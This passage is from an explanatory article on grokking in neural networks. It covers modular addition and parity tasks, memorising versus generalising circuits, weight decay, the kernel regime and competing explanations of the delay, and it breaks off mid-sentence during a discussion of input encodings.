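# When Grokking Occurs: Problem Difficulty, the Cost of Generalising and Limited Training Data

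## What grokking is and how it is measured

Grokking sometimes happens when people train neural networks. A network first learns to answer its training examples but fails on unseen ones. Then, after a long stretch with no apparent improvement, it begins to answer unseen examples correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI noticed the effect in 2021 and named it after a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely.

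In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of binary operations. A binary operation, such as addition, takes two symbols and returns a third, and its table lists the answer for every pair. The researchers hid part of each table, trained a network on the rest and tested it on the hidden answers. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90. The network could learn a number's properties only from the equations in which it appeared.

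In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, a form of division in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. The full table holds 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. Its accuracy on that half came close to 100 per cent within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the hidden half barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The network's loss on the hidden half, a measure of its error, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, which would have been a good reason to stop training early. They chose the settings to show how late the improvement can start. They found such delays typical when the network had barely enough examples to generalise, and the two accuracy curves were closer together when it had more.

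### Two example tasks

Much of the later research uses modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and has to output (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a random guess is right less than 1 per cent of the time. Researchers often train on 30 per cent of the pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), for instance, uses about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing.

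Three-bit parity is a simpler task still. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network to decide whether the first three of thirty random bits contain an odd number of ones. For example, a sequence that starts with 010 counts as odd and one that starts with 011 does not. The other 27 bits are noise. The network trained on 1,200 of the roughly one billion possible sequences. The task is useful because the researchers know beforehand what a correct solution looks like inside the network. A network that has learned the rule ignores the last 27 bits, while one that has memorised its training sequences uses all thirty. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, so a test accuracy that would be high for modular addition may be no better than chance for parity.

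### Loss, weights and circuits

Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the training set, and check it on examples they held back, the test set, which many of the papers call the validation set. A training step is one adjustment of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. When every step uses all the training examples, each step is one epoch.

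For each possible answer the network computes a score, the logit, and its prediction is the answer with the highest one. To turn logits into probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The cross-entropy loss for an example is then

loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer),

averaged over the training set. Suppose that in modular addition the correct answer has a logit of 5 and the other 112 answers have logits of 0. The correct answer gets a probability of 57 per cent, and the loss is 0.56. With a logit of 10 instead of 5 the probability is 99.5 per cent and the loss 0.005. (Equal probabilities for all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.) The prediction is right at either logit, so accuracy stays the same while the loss falls a hundredfold. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, use this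 leftover loss to explain why a network goes on changing after it has every training example right.

The easiest way for training to raise the logits further is to make the weights larger. The parameter norm measures their overall size: square every weight, add the squares and take the square root. Weight decay is a penalty on that norm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training reduces as

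total loss = cross-entropy loss + α × ½ × (parameter norm)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling every weight quadruples the penalty, so at some point larger logits cost more than they bring in. Pearce and colleagues used a variant for the parity task that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to push useless weights all the way to zero. Weight decay is common in grokking experiments but not universal. Power and colleagues used it in most of theirs and left it out of the division run.

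Varma and colleagues also describe networks in terms of circuits, which are internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits. A memorising circuit stores the training answers and fails on unseen inputs, whereas a generalising circuit computes the rule behind the data and works on both training and unseen inputs. Training accuracy does not distinguish them, because either can produce a perfect score. When Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, their networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set, including on the altered equations. A network can contain both kinds of circuit at once, with their logits added together. In Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, the memorising circuit dominates early in training and the generalising circuit later takes over.

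### The rule inside the network

We know in some detail what a generalising circuit for modular addition can look like. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the mod 113 addition table and found that it adds by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums past 112 wrap around. The network first represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles. It multiplies these together, following the trigonometric identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), to obtain the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. It then gives each candidate answer c a logit built from terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which are largest when c is correct. Here w =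 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates the answers easily. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

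The researchers checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, which strongly suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, followed the same rule, using three or four frequencies each.

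Nanda and colleagues also used deletion to track the circuit as it formed. They computed an excluded loss, which is the loss on the training set after removing the five frequencies, and a restricted loss, which is the loss when only those frequencies and a constant remain. Removing the frequencies should barely affect a network that answers from memory. In the first 1,400 epochs the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the rotation rule. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, a phase they call cleanup, while the sum of the squared weights fell sharply. They think weight decay was by then removing what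 remained of the memorising circuit.

This is good evidence that the circuit exists well before test accuracy jumps, but it is available only in hindsight, because both measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. All five of their networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times in each.

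Training can also find solutions other than this exact form of rotation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work that named the mechanism the "Clock" and found that different training settings produced different circuits. The same trigonometry appears in other tasks and networks. Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime p, excluding zero, is equivalent to addition modulo p − 1 with the numbers relabelled, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on multiplication uses this equivalence. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network groks addition using periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

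### Why the jump looks sudden

Test accuracy can jump suddenly even when the network changes gradually, partly because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose that on some test pair the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 6, while the generalising circuit's logit for the right answer climbs slowly from 0. The prediction stays wrong until that logit passes 6. If each circuit is about as strong on most other test pairs, thousands of predictions flip at nearly the same time. Pearce and colleagues saw something similar in the parity task. Most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, and the test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the 27 noise bits.

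Plotting the curves on a logarithmic time axis exaggerates the effect. Power and colleagues plotted their division run this way, so each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. If such an axis runs from step 1 to step 1,000,000, the first 1,000 steps fill half of it, and everything from step 100,000 onward is squeezed into the last sixth. On an ordinary axis, the fitting of the training set would be too narrow to see, and the period in which the network learned to generalise would cover nine-tenths of the plot. Still, the axis does not create the jump. In the run that Nanda and colleagues studied, the test loss stayed flat for about 8,000 epochs and then fell within the next 4,600, which is abrupt on any axis.

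### Measuring the delay

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, put a number on the effect. In their definition

generalisation delay = max(0, E_test − E_train),

where E_train is the first epoch at which training accuracy reaches 99 per cent and E_test the first at which test accuracy reaches 98 per cent. They set the test threshold lower because some networks sat just above 98 per cent for many epochs before closing the last gap, and they did not want to count that as grokking. With unequal thresholds a network can cross the one for test accuracy first, and the maximum turns what would be a negative delay into zero.

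The delay varies widely, even on a single task. In Nanda and colleagues' mod 113 experiment, it was roughly 10,000 epochs. A transformer trained on the same problem in *ExPLAIND* (2025) reached nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800 and perfect test accuracy at step 1,939, a delay of about 1,100 steps. In Power and colleagues' division run, the delay was close to a million steps, or on the order of 100,000 epochs at the batch size they normally used. Because the delay depends on the network, settings and data of a particular training run, a single figure for "modular addition" in general means little.

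There is also no agreed minimum delay. Song and Ye count any positive delay, but to guard against flukes they call grokking consistent only if a delay appears in all ten runs from different random starts. A delay of three epochs and one of 100,000 both satisfy the formula, but only the second fits the usual description of a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training set. Accuracy thresholds also vary, and *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) uses 90 per cent.

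### Outcomes that are not grokking

A network can also generalise immediately, with test accuracy rising alongside training accuracy and a delay of zero. It can memorise permanently, with high training accuracy but test accuracy that never catches up, or it can fail to fit even the training set. Liu and colleagues called these outcomes comprehension, memorisation and confusion, and mapped where each occurs, along with grokking, as they varied learning rates and weight decay. The delay is undefined for memorisation and confusion, because a network that memorises permanently has no E_test and one that fails to fit the training set has neither E_test nor E_train.

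Pearce and colleagues produced all four outcomes on the parity task by increasing the weight decay. They trained more than a thousand networks, nine for each combination of settings. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised the training data. A moderate amount led to grokking. With more, training and test loss fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing.

Permanent memorisation is the hardest of these to establish, because a network might still generalise after the experiment ends. Power and colleagues usually stopped at 100,000 steps. Had they done so in the division run, they would have seen perfect training accuracy and almost no generalisation, and could reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised. Comparison with a matched run that does grok is more convincing evidence than a longer run. Tian and colleagues made such a comparison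 using addition modulo 97, changing only how they divided the table in half. A random split produced grokking. They then made splits that always kept a + b and b + a in the same half, so that no test pair had its mirror image in the training set. With the same network and training settings and about as many training examples, test accuracy stayed low throughout ten runs. When they relaxed the constraint, so that only around 70 per cent of mirrored pairs shared a half, grokking gradually returned.

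## The three conditions and who proposed them

The same network can grok one task and generalise immediately on another, and a small change in the settings or the amount of data can remove the delay altogether. Several groups have listed what has to be in place for grokking to occur. Taken together, their lists come to three conditions:

1. The problem is hard. The network can store the answers to its training examples well before it learns the rule behind them.
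2. The general rule is slow to learn but cheaper than memorising. Once the network has learned it, the rule produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm.
3. The training data are limited. There are few enough examples for the network to memorise, but enough that memorising them costs more than the rule.

On an easy problem, the network learns the rule as quickly as it could memorise the answers, so generalisation is not delayed. If the rule needs larger weights than memorising does, weight decay pushes the network away from the rule, and the network keeps relying on memorised answers however long it trains. With unlimited data, every training step uses new examples, so the network can lower its training loss only by learning something that also works on examples it has not seen.

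The conditions overlap. A hard problem and a slowly learned rule are nearly the same thing, although "slow" here means slow compared with memorising: a rule that takes 10,000 epochs to learn causes no delay if memorising takes 10,000 epochs too. The amount of data also affects both speed and cost. For a training set of D examples, let T_mem and T_gen be the number of epochs the network needs to memorise them and to learn the rule. Let N_mem and N_gen be the parameter norms at which the two circuits produce equally large logits. The conditions then predict grokking when

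T_gen(D) is much larger than T_mem(D), and N_gen is smaller than N_mem(D).

With too little data, memorising is more efficient than learning the rule, so the network never stops memorising, while with too much it learns the rule about as soon as it fits the training set. "Limited data" therefore means the range of D that satisfies both inequalities, which may not exist for some tasks.

### How the list developed

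The three conditions combine accounts published in 2022 and 2023, and no single paper states them in exactly these words. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum proposed an early version in August 2022, in which grokking requires a phase transition, regularisation and limited data. Nanda and colleagues restated it in an appendix to their paper on modular addition.

They use "phase transition" to mean a short stretch of training in which a network goes from being bad at something to being good at it. They saw such jumps even when they trained networks on fresh examples at every step, which made memorising impossible. This suggests that the difficulty lies in the rule itself. Regularisation is anything in the training procedure that favours simpler solutions, such as weight decay. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay in their modular addition experiments,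 but a penalty on the weights' absolute values never led to grokking there.

They argue that a memorised solution becomes more complex with every training example, while the rule stays the same size, so at some number of examples the rule becomes simpler. Just beyond that number, regularisation slightly favours the rule, but the rule is hard to reach, so the network memorises first. It keeps memorising until the benefit of a better fit no longer outweighs the penalty on larger weights. It can then keep the fit and simplify its weights by moving towards the rule. As the rule gets stronger, the stored answers contribute less to the fit, until the cleanup phase begins.

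Nanda and colleagues called this explanation speculative and the evidence for it only suggestive. They wrote that the two complexities must cross at some point, but a small task may run out of examples first, as Varma and colleagues point out for small sets of possible inputs. For example, the addition table modulo 5 has only 25 entries, and storing all of them might well be less complex for a network than learning to add by rotation.

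Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, described the conditions in terms of patterns, the mechanisms a network uses to classify its inputs. They claimed that grokking occurs when a network first learns patterns that generalise poorly, and more slowly learns patterns that generalise well and that training ultimately favours. They applied the same description to double descent, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again as training time or network size increases.

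They backed the claim with a small mathematical model. The share of training examples that a pattern classifies correctly at time t follows an S-shaped curve,

p(t) = m / (1 + e^(−s(t − b))),

where m is the highest share it can reach, s is its learning speed and b is the time at which it is halfway there. The model gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. For test examples, each pattern also has a generalisation score g between 0 and 1. When several patterns succeed on an example, the model averages their scores.

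Suppose an overfitting pattern with g = 0 handles every training example, and a slower pattern with g = 1 handles half of them. Training accuracy is 100 per cent. Where only the overfitting pattern succeeds, it contributes nothing to test accuracy. Where both succeed, their average score is 0.5, so test accuracy is 25 per cent overall. Even when the slow pattern handles every example, test accuracy is only 50 per cent. To get full grokking, Davies and colleagues made the slow pattern "preferred", so that its score replaces the average wherever it succeeds. The two test accuracies then become 50 and 100 per cent. In this model, slow learning explains the delay, but the network would never generalise fully without the preference.

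The researchers set both the preference and the learning speeds by hand, so the model cannot explain why a real network would have them. It does show that a hard problem can have easy parts. In division modulo 97, zero divided by any other number is zero. Davies and colleagues found that the network learned this early, which briefly raised test accuracy above chance. As the network memorised the other equations, its accuracy on the rest of the test set fell below chance.

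Varma and colleagues replaced the vague preference with a measurable quantity, efficiency, which is how large a logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. Their three ingredients are that a generalising circuit exists alongside a memorising one, that it is more efficient, and that it is learned more slowly. They credited Davies and colleagues with the most closely related list and noted that Nanda and colleagues took a similar view in an appendix.

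The amount of data is not one of their ingredients, but it affects one of them, efficiency. A network needs extra parameter norm to store a new training example only if it doesn't already answer it correctly. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the rule's efficiency stays constant, and their later measurements were consistent with this. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient. It gives a lower limit for "enough data", which Nanda and colleagues' list left undefined, but comparing efficiencies doesn't show how much data would make the delay disappear.

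### Other accounts

Later in 2023, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed a rather different list of conditions in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In their account, a network first fits the training set as well as it can with its initial internal features, and only later adapts those features to the task. The early phase, in which the features barely change and the network behaves like a linear model, is called the kernel regime. They expect delayed generalisation if the initial features suit the task badly, the network begins in the kernel regime, and the dataset is of intermediate size.

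They can say roughly what "intermediate" means for a simple task, predicting a quadratic function of many input numbers. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of inputs for a model with fixed features, but only in proportion to the number of inputs for a network that adapts its features. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the range for grokking is therefore between about 100 and 10,000 examples. Below that range, even an adaptable network lacks the data to generalise, and above it the starting features are already good enough.

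This list has the same condition on data as the others, and it adds a reason for the slow learning, which Varma and colleagues left as an open question. It differs on efficiency, because Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay while the parameter norm was rising. In their account, the general rule need not have a smaller parameter norm than memorisation.

Liu (2023), in *Competing Theories of Grokking*, summarised the theories of the time on one page and found that they shared a common picture. A memorising solution and a generalising solution exist in different parts of the space of possible weights, and some force moves the network from one to the other. The theories differed on what separates the solutions, such as parameter norm, sparsity or learning speed. They also differed on whether the force is weight decay, the ordinary gradual progress of training, or instability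 in Adam, a common training algorithm. On this reading, "cheaper than memorising" is one answer to what drives the change.

In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, an informal discussion from 2023, Kaarel and Dmitry examine the reasoning behind a three-part list of difficulty, complexity and data, though they don't give such a list themselves. Kaarel attributes the efficiency of a generalising circuit to reuse, since it uses the same weights for many examples, while a memorising network uses some of its weights for each example separately. Kaarel is unsure why memorising should come first and whether the explanation still works without weight decay. Dmitry suggests that storing a single example takes effectively one weight, which training can find quickly, whereas the parts of a large circuit help little until many of them are in place.

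Dmitry also reported that memorising often does not come first. In most of the modular addition networks that he and Nina Rimsky had trained, generalisation improved sharply long before training accuracy passed 50 per cent. He still called this grokking, because he used the word for any sudden improvement on unseen examples, but by the usual definition those networks did not grok. So even on the standard task, whether generalisation is delayed depends on the network's design.

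The lists match up as follows:

| Account | Hard problem, slowly learned rule | Rule cheaper than memorising | Limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Phase transition, even with unlimited data | Regularisation favours the simpler solution | Yes, just enough to favour the rule |
| Davies and colleagues | Patterns that generalise well come after faster ones that do not | Training ultimately favours the slow patterns | Not in the list |
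| Varma and colleagues | Network learns the generalising circuit more slowly | Generalising circuit is more efficient | Not in the list, but data size determines efficiency |
| Kumar and colleagues | Starting features suit the task badly, and training begins in the kernel regime | No equivalent | Yes, an intermediate amount |

### A simulation with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues tested whether their ingredients are enough to produce grokking by building a model with almost nothing else in it. They replaced the two circuits with fixed lookup tables, one for the rule (G) and one for memory (M). For each input, a table gives one of the 113 possible answers a score of 1 and the rest 0. The rule table is correct on every input, while the memory table is correct on training inputs and wrong on test inputs.

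Training cannot alter the tables. It can only adjust how strongly each one counts, through the weights w_G and w_M:

logit = w_G × o_G + w_M × o_M,

where o_G and o_M are the scores from the two tables. On a training input the correct answer has a logit of w_G + w_M. On a test input the correct answer has w_G and one wrong answer has w_M, so the prediction is right only if w_G is larger than w_M.

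Suppose the weights on memory and the rule add up to 6. The cross-entropy loss on the training set is then 0.245, however the total is divided between them. If memory has all of it, the test loss is 6.2, which is worse than the 4.7 for a pure guess. If the rule has eight-ninths of it, the test loss is only 0.44. Because the training loss is the same for every division, any preference for one over another has to come from weight decay.

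To represent efficiency, Varma and colleagues gave each table a parameter norm, P_G or P_M, which is its cost when its weight is 1. In the main run P_G was 1 and P_M was 2. They also needed to know how cost rises with weight. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. Conversely, making the output w times larger requires a norm w^(1/κ) times larger. They therefore set the norms to

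w_G^(1/κ) × P_G and w_M^(1/κ) × P_M,

with κ = 1.2, and penalised the sum of their squares.

With a total weight of 6, that sum is about 79 if memory has all the weight and about 20 if the rule has all of it. The cheapest division costs about 18 and still leaves memory with a small share, because the cost of each table rises faster than its weight. Varma and colleagues proved that for κ below 2, the best weights are proportional to

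P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)),

which for κ = 1.2 is 1/P³. A table that costs twice as much should have one-eighth of the weight. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution gives all the weight to the cheapest table. The value of κ therefore determines whether some memory survives at the end of training, even when the rule is clearly more efficient.

Varma and colleagues also needed a way to make one weight change more slowly than the other. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would lower the loss, and w_G and w_M do equally well on the training set. The researchers therefore split each weight into a product of two subweights, w_G = w_G1 × w_G2 and w_M = w_M1 × w_M2, and trained the subweights. How fast one subweight changes depends on the size of the other, so a small starting value slows down the whole product.

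Both w_G1 and w_M1 started at 0, which made all the logits zero. In the main run, w_M2 started at 1 and w_G2 at 0.005, so on the first training step w_G1 moved only 0.005 times as far as w_M1. Because w_G is w_G1 multiplied by w_G2, which was also 0.005 times the size of w_M2, w_G was 40,000 times smaller than w_M after that step. The gap narrowed as the subweights of the rule reinforced each other. This setup crudely imitates a circuit whose parts are of little use until the others are in place.

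The researchers reported three runs:

- With all the ingredients present, the model grokked. Memory took over quickly, and the test loss stayed high. The rule's weight began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, after which it replaced most of the memory, the test loss fell and the total parameter norm dropped.
- When they raised P_G from 1 to 4, making the rule twice as expensive as memory, the rule never grew and the test loss stayed high throughout. By the formula above, even the best solution would give the rule only one-eighth of memory's weight, too little to correct any test prediction.
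- When they set P_G back to 1 and started both w_G2 and w_M2 at 1, the rule had at least as much weight as memory throughout. The test loss fell almost together with the training loss, with no grokking. (The paper's caption for this run says that the first subweights were equal, but those start at zero in every run. Its table of settings shows that the researchers changed the second.)

In this simulation of a constructed model, a rule that is efficient but slow to learn is enough to produce the characteristic curves of grokking, without any sudden discovery, random jump or change in the data. Both efficiency and slowness are needed at these settings, since removing either one removed the effect.

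The simulation is much weaker evidence about real networks, and Varma and colleagues did not present it as a quantitative prediction of how those networks train. It starts with a finished rule and only has to strengthen it, whereas a real network has to construct its rule. The 200-fold difference between the starting subweights is a choice, so the simulation cannot explain why real generalising circuits develop slowly or how slow they need to be. It also does not test the limited-data condition, because the number of training examples is not in the equations and P_M stays at 2 however many answers the memory table contains.

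All three runs also used the same strength of weight decay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that networks fail with too little or too much weight decay in modular arithmetic, as in the parity task. According to Pearce and colleagues, changing the model size can also make grokking disappear. A task and dataset that meet all three conditions may therefore not produce grokking if the training settings are wrong.

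Real networks may also contain more than two kinds of circuit. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of the sharp jump assumes that no circuits fall between the quickly learned, inefficient memorising ones and the slowly learned, efficient generalising ones. They think this holds for tasks such as modular arithmetic. But a language model needs separate circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect these to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned.

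## Why the problem must be hard

For grokking, a problem is hard when the features a network starts with do not reveal the rule. A feature is any quantity the network computes from its input, such as the output of a single neuron. Before training, random weights determine these features. If some of them track the answer, training strengthens them, and test accuracy rises along with training accuracy. If none do, the network can still lower its loss by using quirks of individual training examples, and it usually does so long before it finds the rule. This difficulty does not depend on how hard the rule looks to a person. Addition modulo 113 takes one line of code, but it is hard for a small network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

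Three-bit parity is hard to learn because the three bits that matter, taken singly or in pairs, predict the label no better than the other 27. The label is odd when the first three bits contain an odd number of 1s, as in 001, 010, 100 and 111. If the first bit is 1, the label is odd for 100 and 111 and even for 101 and 110, so knowing that bit leaves the chances at 50 per cent. Knowing two bits is no better, because the third still decides the answer. Only the right group of three predicts the label, and there are 4,060 ways to choose three bits from thirty.

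The network can also use chance correlations between individual bits and the label. In a training set of 1,200 sequences, any single bit agrees with the label about 600 times, with a typical deviation of 17. Using these deviations lowers the training loss right away, although they don't help on new sequences. Pearce and colleagues mention that memorising may also come first because there are many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it.

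### Fitting with the starting features

Kumar and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. As long as training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values w₀, the network's output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output would change if each weight changed a little. These numbers act as the network's starting features. They stay fixed while the approximation holds, which is why a network in the kernel regime behaves like a linear model. The kernel is

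K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

It is large when a training step on x also changes the output for x′, so it shows which inputs the untrained network treats as similar.

For their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction in the space of inputs. They gave each neuron the response h + (ε/2)h², so a larger ε gives the starting features a larger quadratic part. With ε = 1 and 100 inputs, the kernel gives linear functions a strength of 1/100 and most quadratic functions a strength of 2/100², or 0.0002. In the kernel regime, a network learns each component of a function at a speed proportional to this strength, so it learns linear patterns fifty times faster than quadratic ones. The target has no linear part, and when the researchers split the test loss into its sources, they found that a spurious linear component had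 made the loss rise early in training. The test loss fell only after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, when the weights began to line up with β.

Lowering ε lengthened the delay, and raising it made test loss fall almost at once. Surprisingly, networks with worse starting features (a lower ε) ended up with lower test loss, apparently because they had to learn better ones. The researchers also varied α, which multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training set, so the features change more slowly and the delay grows. When α is small, the delay disappears. The longest delays came from combining a low ε with a large α, which gave the network unsuitable features that it was slow to change.

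### Raising the difficulty step by step

The parameter ε exists only in that one model. To compare tasks more generally, Kumar and colleagues used the alignment between the initial kernel and the labels:

alignment = yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ × ‖y‖²).

Here y is the list of test labels, K₀ is the table of kernel values for every pair of test examples before training, and ‖K₀‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The numerator is the sum of all the kernel values, each multiplied by the labels of its two examples. Suppose there are two test examples, and the kernel value is 1 between each example and itself and 0.8 between the two. If both labels are 1, the alignment is 3.6 / (1.81 × 2) = 0.99. If one label is 1 and the other −1, it is 0.4 / (1.81 × 2) = 0.11. The untrained network treats the two inputs as nearly the same, which helps if they share a label and hurts otherwise. *Two Speeds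 of Learning* (2026) describes a closely related score, computed from the last layer only, that rises as a grokking network moves from its starting features to learned ones.

Kumar and colleagues then made a task whose difficulty they could set directly. They kept the same random inputs but replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial kernel table. An eigenvector is a list of labels y that the table only rescales, so that K₀y = λy. Substituting this into the formula gives an alignment of λ / ‖K₀‖, so choosing an eigenvector with a smaller λ makes the task harder for the same network on the same inputs.

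Training and test loss fell together when the first eigenvector was used as labels. The network grokked with the 70th eigenvector, but with the 100th it fitted the training set and did not generalise.

This is the most direct evidence that grokking occurs in a middle range of difficulty, but it comes from a small artificial experiment, and the numbers 70 and 100 apply only to that experiment. An eigenvector is a list of labels for a particular set of examples, and the 100th may not follow a rule that any network could express compactly. The network may therefore have failed on it as much because there was no usable rule as because the rule was hard to find. Kumar and colleagues expected the network to learn the features if it had much more data.

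### Why modular addition is hard

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, asked why so many different networks fail to generalise early in training on modular addition. Their explanation starts with how the networks receive each number, which is as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the number. If someone renamed all the numbers before training, the network would learn the renamed addition table exactly as well as the original. The researchers call a training method with this symmetry permutation-equivariant.

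In the kernel regime, this symmetry makes it hard to generalise from few examples. A kernel method fixes its measure of similarity before it sees any data, and after training on n examples it can produce only weighted sums of n fixed functions. Because of the symmetry, it must do equally well on addition and on every shuffled version of the addition table, and n functions are too few to approximate them all unless n is very large.

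Mohamadi and colleagues proved this for two forms of the task. In the regression form, the network receives a, b and a candidate answer c, and must output p if c is correct and 0 otherwise. There are p³ such triples. A network that always outputs 0 is wrong by p on one triple in p, so its average squared error is p. For some constant C that doesn't depend on p, any permutation-equivariant kernel method trained on fewer than C × p³ triples has an expected test error of at least p/2. For p = 113, that is an error of at least 56.5, compared with 113 for always outputting 0. In the classification form, where the network chooses among p answers for each of p² pairs, the same kind of bound holds when there are fewer than C × p² training pairs.

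A network that has left the kernel regime can do much better. Mohamadi and colleagues considered networks with one hidden layer that fit the training set perfectly while no single weight exceeds a fixed bound. For regression they proved, with high probability, that

test error ≤ constant × (p²/n) × (log³ n + (1/p) log(1/δ)) × p,

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. The error is therefore small once n is well above p², apart from logarithmic factors. For classification, the share of wrong answers is at most about √(p^(5/3)/n), again ignoring logarithms, provided that the logit for the correct answer beats every other by at least p on the training set.

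| Form of the task | All possible examples | Needed in the kernel regime | Enough with bounded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | p³ | At least C × p³ | About p² |
| Classification | p² | At least C × p² | About p^(5/3) |

Ignoring constants, when p = 113, p² is 0.9 per cent of all the triples, and p^(5/3) is about 2,640 pairs, or 21 per cent of the addition table. When p = 613, p^(5/3) is only 12 per cent of the table. So as p grows, there is a widening range of training set sizes from which a network can learn the rule only after it changes its features. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently wide network can fit the training set perfectly within the kernel regime, so the early features are good enough for memorising but useless for generalising.

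Their experiments fit this account. In networks with one hidden layer and in a one-layer transformer, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) reports a similar result from a single run on addition modulo 17. That network fitted 158 training pairs by about step 400 and reached 90 per cent test accuracy around step 10,500, and its features were still changing substantially in between.

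The proof gives no value for C, so it does not settle whether 30 per cent of the mod 113 table is too little for a kernel method. It also concerns squared error, and as Mohamadi and colleagues point out, a network can have a large squared error and still rank the correct answer first every time. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy. The proof does not predict when the network will leave the kernel regime. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, a 2026 paper that reviews this line of work, notes that studies tracking the kernel show that features change but do not identify the cause.

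Kumar and colleagues also found evidence that leaving the kernel regime does not fully explain grokking. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition departed from its linear approximation early and still grokked. They concluded that the switch from fixed to learned features is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

### Changing the inputs and keeping the rule

If difficulty depends on features, it should be possible to create or remove a delay by changing how the inputs look without changing the rule. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) did this in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, using six tasks that combine two numbers modulo 7. They attached 10, 20, 30 or 40 irrelevant random bits to each input, which left the correct answers unchanged. On all six tasks the delay grew with the number of random bits. The growth looked roughly exponential, meaning that each additional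 ten bits multiplied the delay by about the same factor.

Miller and colleagues explain that every uninformative bit adds new ways to fit the training set, even though the rule ignores these bits. Besides changing how hard the rule is to find, the random bits distinguish examples that would otherwise be identical, since there are only 49 pairs of numbers modulo 7. This makes the examples easier to store separately. The training set also covers a far smaller share of the possible inputs. The result therefore supports the idea that irrelevant features lengthen the delay, but it can't isolate the reason. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds, in a simplified model that can be solved exactly, that leftover contributions from irrelevant inputs can hold test accuracy down even after the model has almost fully learned the useful feature.

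Supplying better features makes the problem easier. Pearce and colleagues first trained a network with 24 neurons and 3,216 weights to add modulo 67 from one-hot inputs, and it grokked. They then built a version that received each number as a point on a circle, given by its sine and cosine. This version reached perfect accuracy with five neurons and 20 trained weights. They wanted a solution simple enough to understand, and did not compare the two networks' delays before generalising.

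Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, made that comparison. They trained networks on 25 per cent of the mod 113 addition table and changed only how they encoded the numbers:

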